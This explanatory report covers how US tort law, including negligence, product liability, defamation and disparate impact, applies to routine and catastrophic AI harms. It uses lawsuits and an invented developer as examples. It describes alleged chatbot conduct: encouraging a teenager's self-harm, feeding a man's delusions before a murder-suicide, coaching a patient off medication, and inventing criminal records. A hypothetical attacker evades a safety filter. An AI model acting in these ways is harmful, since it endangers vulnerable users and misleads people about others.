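# Can one liability regime cover both everyday AI injuries and AI catastrophes?

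## What liability is for, and the two kinds of harm

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If a driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue, and a court can order the driver to pay for the hospital bill and lost wages. In the United States, most liability rules belong to tort law. A tort is an act or omission that causes harm the law recognizes. State judges built up tort law case by case, and state legislatures and Congress have since changed it by statute.

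People now bring such claims against the companies that build AI systems. Parents, for instance, have sued over the suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots. Lawmakers are also drafting rules for disasters that no AI system has yet caused, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a power grid. The defendants would often be the same few companies, so a single set of rules for both kinds of harm is appealing. Whether it can work depends partly on what liability is supposed to achieve.

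### Compensation and deterrence

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as the purposes of tort law. Compensation means that the person who caused an injury pays the person who suffered it.

Deterrence works before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a landlord could fix a loose stair for $200. Left unrepaired, the stair has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10,000 injury this year, which is an average cost of $1,000. If the tenants bear that cost, the landlord saves $200 by doing nothing. But when the landlord has to pay for injuries, fixing the stair saves him $800 on average, so he will do it without an inspector's order.

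Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision a negative externality. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that this is the core problem with the most advanced AI, because developers create risks that other people bear. Liability, he argues, shifts those risks back to the developers. He adds that expecting to pay changes a company's decisions more than the eventual award does. A liability rule therefore deters very little if everyone can see in advance that no court will be able to collect.

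Damages usually both compensate victims and deter harm, but a policy can do one without the other. A government fund could pay every victim in full while the company responsible pays nothing, and a fine payable to the Treasury would penalize the company but leave the victims with nothing. So people who agree that "AI companies should be liable" may still want quite different laws.

### The basic legal terms

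Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The standard example is a driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove cause, the claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was close enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen this sort of harm.

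Courts also look at carelessness quite narrowly. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Weil points out that after a crash a court will ask whether the driver of an SUV was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether the driver needed such a large car. He expects that if an AI developer ran all the standard safety tests, a court is similarly unlikely to consider whether releasing the model was reasonable in the first place.

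Under strict liability, defendants must pay for harm they cause even if they took every sensible precaution. Weil's examples are a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and a blasting crew whose rubble hits a passer-by. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that put other people at serious risk even when done carefully.

Product liability is liability for harm caused by a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, such as a kettle handle that snaps off and scalds the cook. The Congressional Research Service classes it as a form of strict liability, because the cook doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts have drifted back toward negligence when the complaint is about design or warnings. The claimant must then show that a reasonable alternative design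 existed or that the warning was inadequate. Liability remains fully strict for manufacturing defects, such as a missing screw in one kettle out of ten thousand. Since a developer typically serves the same model to many users, most complaints about AI will presumably concern design and warnings, so even under "strict product liability" claimants could often have to prove something close to negligence.

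Compensatory damages cover the claimant's loss. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbor's fence owes $3,000. In injury cases, compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter. A man who punches a stranger may owe the dental bill plus a further amount because he did it on purpose. Courts reserve punitive damages for particularly bad conduct, and both statutes and the Constitution can limit their size.

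### How routine injuries and catastrophes differ

In this report, a routine injury is harm to one person or a few, of a kind courts already handle, such as self-harm after chatbot use, defamation, or discrimination by a hiring program. Catastrophic harm is mass death or injury, or a very large financial loss. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sets the threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

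| | Routine injury | Catastrophic harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | Regular; new suits keep arriving | Rare, with no AI case so far |
| Victims | Usually a person with a name | Hundreds or more, possibly a whole population |
| Proof of cause | Difficult, but familiar to courts | Difficult, with little precedent and perhaps little surviving evidence |
| Size against the defendant's assets | Usually small | Possibly many times larger |
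| Courts afterward | Working normally | Possibly not working at all |

The exceptions to this table matter almost as much as the table.

Everyday AI injuries and AI catastrophes differ most clearly in frequency. On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents injured users and their families, announced three new suits against OpenAI. Eleven days later, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, filed another. According to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut back the medication that controlled her epilepsy. Courts and insurers can learn from a stream of cases like this. They have no such record for catastrophes, and informed people disagree about whether to expect one. Moody's, writing for insurers, contrasts *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent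 AI wipes out humanity by 2030, with the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades.

The victims of routine injuries are usually easy to identify. Adam Raine was 16 and Sewell Setzer III was 14 when they died, and their parents brought the suits. Discrimination is an exception, because an applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that a program was involved, let alone that it was biased. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says in *AI Civil Rights Act*, its campaign page for the bill of that name, that people often discover such harm too late to do anything about it.

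Cause is hard to prove for both everyday injuries and catastrophes. The Raine family has chat logs, which is more than most claimants have, and OpenAI still disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company blamed his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. In discrimination cases, the ACLU of Oregon notes, claimants need statistics about an algorithm, which the company may withhold as a trade secret. The Future of Life Institute makes nearly the same complaint about catastrophes, where the developer would hold the evidence on design, training and safety choices. The two kinds of harm look more alike in this respect than people tend to assume, and a rule that gave claimants access to developers' records would help both sets of victims.

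The size of the loss also separates the two kinds of harm, at least for large companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far, and treats catastrophic risks separately. In Weil's example, an AI system kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, and beyond that point the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets (lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof).

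Small companies can get into financial trouble much sooner. Character.AI, the chatbot company that Sewell Setzer's mother sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company and Google had agreed earlier in the year to settle several families' suits. The company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely from computing and staff costs, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. But it hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the claims against it together. Its filing listed assets of at most $100 million, and families with ordinary claims now have to worry about whether there will be money to pay them.

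The last row of the table applies only to the worst events. Nobody can sue over human extinction, as Weil says, and a lesser disaster could still leave a country without functioning courts. An accident that killed 150 people would leave the courts intact, and a large developer could probably pay the damages, yet it would count as catastrophic under the Future of Life Institute's bill. Harm is also added up over any 12-month period, so on its face a hundred separate deaths in a year could meet the bill's threshold. The lower end of "catastrophic harm" therefore has a lot in common with routine injury.

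### Who wants what from liability

On October 7, 2026, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft AI proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The two proposals correspond fairly well to two constituencies.

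One group, which includes civil-rights organizations, consumer and child-safety groups, and claimants' lawyers, works on present harms. They want victims to be able to get into court and win. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations asks for a private right of action, which would let injured people, and not only officials, sue under a statute. The coalition also asks for independent audits and for Congress not to displace state laws. Its main demand is disparate-impact liability. Under that rule, as the Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) explains, a hiring program that in practice disadvantages a group such as women is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and no less discriminatory design exists. Nobody has to prove that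 the developer meant to discriminate.

These groups care about deterrence too. The coalition's letter warns that a requirement to prove intent would reward developers for staying ignorant of what their systems do. This combination of aims is much older than AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes consumer advocates as wanting strong product liability both to compensate the injured and to make products safer. Some of these groups also want strict liability for everyday chatbot injuries, as in the pending New Jersey bill described in National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, so strict liability is not proposed only for catastrophes.

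People who work on catastrophic risk care mostly about deterrence. Compensation after an enormous disaster may be impossible, so they want liability to give developers a reason to spend money on safety now or to delay a release. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for the catastrophic risks they run when a smaller accident exposes those risks, since after a catastrophe it would be too late.

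Some people and groups belong to both constituencies. Encode AI, an advocacy group, co-sponsored California's SB 53, a 2025 bill on frontier models (the most capable models, which bills define by training compute or training cost). Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and other child-safety groups signed Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025). SB 53 is mainly about transparency and whistleblowers, so this is only weak evidence of agreement about lawsuits. The AI LEAD Act, a federal product-liability bill, provides better evidence. The summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* page lists Encode AI, the trial lawyers' association and several parents' groups among the bill's endorsers.

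The Future of Life Institute is also concerned with both kinds of harm. Alongside its catastrophe bill, it published a second bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which would apply ordinary product liability to frontier models and gives a child's suicide and a terrorist's bioweapon as examples of the harms. The two bills would therefore create a shared rule for both kinds of harm and add a stricter one for catastrophes alone.

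### An invented example: developer D

The trade-offs are easier to follow with numbers. Developer D is an invented company that trains and releases frontier models. Its figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of anything real.

D can pay at most $50 billion. Its products cause $2 billion of routine injuries a year. Each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 20 chance of a near miss. A near miss is an event that does limited harm but shows that the same cause could have led to a catastrophe. D's near miss would cost $200 million and have fewer than 100 victims.

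The catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, so it costs an average of $1 billion a year. That is half the cost of all the routine injuries together, although D has about a 99% chance of getting through any given decade without a catastrophe. Near misses are 50 times as frequent as catastrophes but cost an average of only $10 million a year. If the catastrophe did happen, D could pay only 5% of the damages.

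D can choose among four precautions. A precaution is any costly step that lowers the chance or size of harm. The last column shows the average harm each precaution would prevent if it were the only one D took.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Effect | Harm avoided per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | $300 million | Halves the chance of catastrophe and of near miss | $505 million |
| Q | $100 million | Halves the chance of near miss only | $5 million |
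| R | $400 million | Halves routine injuries | $1 billion |
| S | $600 million | Cuts routine injuries by a quarter and the chance of catastrophe by a fifth | $700 million |

P, R and S each prevent more harm than they cost, so each is worth taking on its own from society's point of view. S is worth its $600 million cost only if both kinds of harm are counted, because it prevents $500 million of routine injuries and $200 million of expected catastrophe. If R is already in place, S would prevent only $450 million of harm, which is less than it costs. Q is a waste of money for society, but it might appeal to D because it suppresses the visible accidents without changing the likelihood of the catastrophe.

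Whether a single regime can deal with both of D's harms comes down to three tests:

- Can both harms share a legal standard, so that a bereaved parent and the survivors of a disaster would have to prove the same things?
- Can they share a set of precautions, or would D respond to one kind of liability by buying R and to the other by buying P?
- Can they share a source of payment, given that D can cover its routine injuries out of its own pocket and a catastrophe would cost 20 times everything it can pay?

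## What people injured by AI can already claim

People have already sued over AI injuries under laws that weren't written for AI. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued for product liability and negligence. People falsely described as criminals in Google's search summaries have sued for defamation, and a job applicant who suspects a screening program of bias has sued under civil-rights statutes. Judges have let several of these claims proceed, mostly at an early stage, before the plaintiffs had to prove their allegations.

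### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her son had talked to the company's chatbots for about ten months, and he fatally injured himself moments after his last exchange with one of them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her case. At this stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling therefore shows which arguments a bereaved parent can make, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

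The first issue for the company was whether what it made counted as a "product", because Florida applies strict product liability only to products. The standard examples are solid objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs, and courts have generally refused to extend the rule to words and ideas. For instance, a mother could not sue the maker of a violent video game under strict product liability after someone who had played the game stabbed her son.

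Judge Anne Conway dealt with this by dividing Garcia's complaints in two. Some were about content, such as sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others were about the app's design. Garcia complained that the company didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or block indecent material, and programmed the characters to imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app is a product for claims about its design. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver, a complaint unrelated to any idea the app expressed.

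Negligence raised a different problem, because people usually have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app was similar to custody. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Conway found that the company took on this duty by releasing the app to the public. She also let the claims against Google proceed, partly because Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and supplied the computing power.

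The broadest defense was the First Amendment, which can protect speech from damages as well as from censorship. Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for them, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the words were speech. She reasoned that speech has to express something, and that the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a language model.

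Eric Goldman, a law professor, disputes both halves of this reasoning in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He writes that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is whose speech they are. He also thinks the line between design and content is illusory, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the app without discussing what it does. That objection seems strong for the stuttering, which is itself text in a message, but weaker for age checks, since a court can decide whether an app verified ages without reading any conversations. Goldman answered that the Constitution forbids the government to require age checks online, so their absence cannot be a defect. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, so his argument now needs at least some qualification.

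No higher court ruled on the matter. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025 (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026), and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. Other judges may find Conway's order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

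### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI on August 26, 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim both strict liability and negligence for a defective design and a failure to warn. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims could still proceed. The parents also bring claims for unfair business practices and wrongful death, and a "survival" claim, the claim Adam could have brought himself had he lived.

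California is a fairly good place to bring a design claim. Once claimants show that a product's design caused their injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In many other states, claimants have to identify a better design.

The parents of Bowen Wan, the engineer with epilepsy, have tried to identify a "reasonable alternative design". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes their use of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice ranks lower. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and could have applied one to prescriptions. The argument is clever because it takes the alternative design from OpenAI's own product,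 but it leaves open whether such a limit would have worked and how much useful medical information it would have blocked for everyone else.

Cause is likely to be harder to prove than defect. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, and OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death on his own misuse of the product. Lawyers for newer claimants seem to be preparing for this. Those representing the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, stress that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Two adults who filed at the same time say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis.

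On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of these suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Under coordination, one judge handles the suits' shared questions before trial, so a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could apply to all of them. Coordination also makes the cases cheaper to bring, since the families can share experts and documents.

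Another group of suits concerns violence against people who may never have used ChatGPT. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in California state court and his in federal court, and both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal suit in April 2026. In a more recent case, a husband alleges that ChatGPT drew up a plan for his wife to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her but dropped the charges for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times.

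Three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raise the issue most directly. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in the gunman's messages or was never designed to recognize a threat. OpenAI answers that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product at all, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The claimants amended their suits, and on November 25, 2026, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. The state of Florida has also sued OpenAI. This report counts these cases as routine injuries, but a developer whose model helped a bioterrorist would raise much the same defense.

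### Defamation

Defamation law protects people's reputations. A claimant in the United States has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and usually that the statement caused harm. To establish fault, public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Private individuals generally have to prove only negligence.

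These rules are hard to apply to a language model, which has no beliefs about whether its output is true, so claimants focus on what the company knew and how careful it was. In *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, the reporter Ken Bensinger counted at least six AI defamation suits in the United States in two years.

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, brought one of the earliest defamation suits over a chatbot's output. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a gun-rights matter, and it produced a false account in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. The court relied on the journalist's admission that he hadn't trusted the answer and had quickly found it to be untrue, and on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also found no evidence of negligence or actual malice and noted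 that Walters had suffered no loss.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has more favorable facts. Customers canceled contracts after reading at the top of Google's search results that the company had settled a deceptive-sales case with the state attorney general. No such case existed. The customers believed the claim, and the company can identify the business it lost. It also tried Google's correction tools before suing. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company will probably need to prove only negligence.

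Disclaimers should therefore matter less in some cases than *Walters* might suggest. A warning helps the defendant when it makes a reader check, as the journalist in *Walters* did, but it does much less to protect someone whose neighbors never check. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026) describes *Murray v. Alphabet*, in which a Utah man says Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, invented sex-crime allegations against him. He says clients then canceled contracts and strangers confronted him in stores. A newspaper couldn't escape liability by printing "some of our articles contain errors" on every page. A company can put a waiver in its terms of service, but the person it defames may never have agreed to those terms.

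Complaints to the company may matter more than disclaimers. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's summaries kept describing him as a convict serving life long after he told the company this was wrong. One summary cited Wikipedia, though he says the article contained no such claim. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. Even if the court decides that he is a public figure, he can argue that Google knew the description was false when its system repeated it. A company that receives thousands of such complaints may reply that it cannot reliably stop a model from generating one particular sentence. How much that excuse protects the company depends on what counts as reasonable care.

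Claimants abroad face different rules. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled against Google over summaries that falsely tied two local publishers to scams, and Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). In Ontario, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is seeking at least $1.5 million after an AI Overview called him a convicted sex offender and a concert host canceled his concert. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that he also argues the product was defectively designed. This argument applies the theory of the chatbot cases to an injury to reputation.

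### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user, but generally not Facebook. The protection does not apply when the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content.

Whether this covers generated text depends on who supplied the text. A developer can argue that the model only rearranges material that other people wrote, in response to a prompt that another person typed. This argument is strongest when a search summary closely paraphrases a web page that contains the lie, and weak when the lie appears nowhere else. Murray says the allegations against him exist only in Google's summary, and Keene says nearly the same about the article Google cited. If they can prove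 this, it is hard to see who besides Google could have provided the information. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected, but he was thinking aloud, and the Court did not decide the question.

Design claims may avoid the statute altogether. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a fatal crash they blamed on a filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim was about the filter itself and not anything a user had posted. Lawyers for chatbot users have good reason to describe their cases the same way, which partly explains why so many complaints are about missing age checks and humanlike mannerisms.

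Section 230 also conflicts with the speech defense, because a company that invokes the statute has to say that the words came from somebody else, but it has to call them its own to claim the First Amendment rights of a speaker. Goldman suggests that a defendant can avoid choosing by relying on users' rights to receive speech, as Character.AI did. It can then defend the words as speech and still deny, in a defamation case, that it published them.

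### Discrimination

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was turned down every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him.

Federal employment law mostly regulates employers, so Mobley had to explain why a software vendor should count as one. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley argued that Workday's customers had made it their agent by letting it decide whom to reject, which is traditionally part of an employer's job. Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory in July 2024, again assuming his allegations were true. He alleged that the software recommended some candidates and screened out others, which is more than carrying out an employer's instructions by rote. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning,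 less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no human had reviewed his application. Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue.

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to be notified of the age discrimination claim over Workday's software and to join it. She had not decided whether the software discriminates. Workday had told the court that employers used the software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Each rejection is a routine injury, if it is an injury at all, but the total harm could be enormous.

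Disparate impact differs from negligence because it starts with results. Suppose a program passes 30% of applicants under 40 and 15% of those over 40, and its vendor tested it as carefully as anyone in the industry. In a negligence case, the testing would be a strong defense. In a disparate-impact case, the claimant can start with the gap itself, and the defendant then has to justify the practice that produced it. In a race or sex case, the defendant must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Age cases are easier to defend because a reasonable factor other than age is enough. A careless vendor whose program happened to pass every group at the same rate would owe nothing under this rule.

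Someone who wins a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the main federal statute on race and sex discrimination at work, can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but compensatory damages for distress and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination. Claimants are also less likely to get help from the government now, because an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order does not stop private suits such as Mobley's.

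### What companies changed after the suits

If liability deters, the suits should have changed how companies build their products. Chatbot developers have made quite a few changes since Garcia sued, but they have rarely given a lawsuit as the reason.

| Date | Change | Stated connection with litigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls | Published the day the Raines sued; refers to "heartbreaking cases" but not to the suit |
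| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | None |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s takes full effect | None; the company cited news reports and questions from regulators |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages to apply teen protections | None |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the suits, from ChatGPT | None; the company said that few people still used it |

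The timing of the changes, especially those in August 2025, suggests that litigation contributed to them, but the dates don't show how much. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September, Adam Raine's father and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee the same month, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Any of these could also have prompted the companies to act, and the lawsuits probably helped bring some of them about.

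The closest link between a lawsuit and a safety measure is a court order. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But OpenAI says it had suspended the account the day before she sued. After the Character.AI settlements, the company and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement about working together on youth safety, but Character.AI had already restricted minors' chats.

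### Three injuries, three rules

An example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose developer D used the best safeguards available, but in one week its model still encouraged a teenager to harm himself, invented a criminal record for a plumber and screened out older applicants. The teenager, the plumber and the applicants all sue, and D responds to each that it was as careful as anyone could reasonably be.

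That answer should defeat the plumber's claim, because he has to prove at least negligence. It is not by itself a defense to the older applicants' claim, because D has to justify the screening criteria, not its own diligence. It defeats the negligence claim by the teenager's family. It is formally irrelevant to their strict product liability claim, but D may be able to raise a version of it if no safer design was feasible.

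So there is no single regime even for routine injuries, and a legislature couldn't easily create one. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that states may not impose defamation liability without fault, at least when the statement concerns a public matter. A bill that made developers strictly liable for "all harm caused by AI" would therefore conflict with the Constitution in many defamation cases. It would also add little to disparate-impact claims, which already require no proof of carelessness. It would mostly affect claims for physical and psychological injuries, which are also the routine harms that most resemble a catastrophe.

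## What existing law would do after an AI catastrophe

Suppose a criminal uses developer D's model to prepare an attack on a train station, and 400 people die. D had installed a filter to block such requests, but the criminal got around it. He has no money, so the families sue D for negligence. At $10 million per death, they could claim $4 billion, which D can afford.

In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND report, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) find that developers already face considerable liability for large-scale harm, especially if they neglect the safety practices of the leading companies. But they also expect courts in different states to disagree on important points. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability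 that clearly applies to AI developers today.

### A duty to strangers

The people in the station never used D's model and had no contract with D, but that should not defeat the claim. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to the RAND report, this duty applies to AI developers by default, even if no legislature ever passes an AI liability law.

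However, judges decide whether a duty exists, and they sometimes refuse to recognize one for policy reasons. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to check that customers have valid licenses, even though some unlicensed buyers will predictably crash. D could argue that a general-purpose model is like a car, an ordinary product that a few customers will abuse.

A person with an ordinary injury can also lose in court partly because the same failure affected so many others. A 77-year-old man fell on the unlit stairs of his apartment building during New York City's 1977 blackout, which affected millions of people. He sued Con Edison, the electricity company, whose gross negligence had caused the outage. New York's highest court dismissed his claim in 1985 because his landlord, not he, bought the power for the stairs, and because the judges worried about "crushing" liability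 if everyone who got hurt in the dark could sue.

Most courts would probably find that D owed the families a duty, since they are claiming for deaths and not for lost profits.

### Breach

To prove a breach, the families have to identify something D should have done and didn't. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and monitor accounts for misuse, a court will typically treat D's failure to do so as strong evidence of negligence, according to RAND. But if D did everything its competitors do, it will look careful, which is why Weil doubts that negligence law can hold a developer liable for deciding to release a model.

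Following industry practice isn't a complete defense. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugboat companies didn't supply radios. The families could likewise argue that the whole industry was careless and that D should have spent $300 million a year on precaution P, which halves the chance of a catastrophe or near miss.

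That argument depends on the annual chance of the catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it is 1 in 1,000, P prevents an average of $505 million of harm and D was careless not to adopt it. If it is 1 in 10,000, P prevents only $55 million and D was right to save its money. An expert witness would have no record of earlier catastrophes to show the jury which figure is correct. But the jurors would know that an attack had happened, which tends to make a risk look larger than it did beforehand.

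D's internal documents might settle the matter, if they exist. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that skips a common test gives claimants evidence of negligence, but if there is no common test for a risk, a developer may be legally safer if it doesn't investigate that risk.

Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behavior when the model has clearly malfunctioned. His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic man's delusions about his mother. The rule would presumably also cover a model that knowingly walked a killer through his plan, but it might not cover one that answered a series of innocent-looking questions. Without such a rule, the families' chances of proving breach are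 roughly even and depend heavily on how D compares with its rivals.

### Would the attacker have managed without the model?

The families must also prove factual cause, meaning that the attack would not have happened or would have failed if D had taken reasonable care. Their claim is probably most likely to fail on this point.

In a civil case, the claimant has to show that their claim is more than 50% likely to be true, as an article in Lawfare explains. Suppose an expert convinces the jury that an attacker like this one would succeed 10% of the time without the model's help and 15% of the time with it. Out of every 15 attacks that succeed with the model's help, 10 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference is therefore only 1 in 3, so all 400 families lose. To win on this evidence alone, they would need to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's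 chances. A developer whose model makes such attacks 50% more likely to succeed could therefore pay nothing, even though it is responsible for a third of the successful attacks.

Chat logs may be better evidence than statistics. If they show that the attacker had been stuck for months and that the model solved his problem, a jury could easily find that he would not have succeeded without it. If they mostly contain facts from library books, the defendant will argue that the attacker could have gone to a library. OpenAI already makes a similar argument about factual information in the Florida State University cases.

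D can also argue that the attack might have happened even if its filter had worked, because the attacker might have switched to a competitor's model or downloaded a free one. The families have to compare what happened with a world in which D was careful, not one in which D's model didn't exist. A judge may not like hearing a company excuse itself by pointing to an equally careless rival, but the argument follows from the ordinary test of cause. Careless competitors therefore make D's own precautions look normal and also make it harder to prove that better ones would have changed anything.

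### The crime in between

Even if D's carelessness made the attack possible, the attacker chose to carry it out. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. But the RAND report calls foreseeability a "pliable concept". Some courts require the crime to have been especially foreseeable, and some may decline to impose liability even when it was.

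Developers publicly discuss the misuse of their models and spend money to prevent it, so D could hardly claim that it had never considered misuse. D would answer that no attack like this had happened before.

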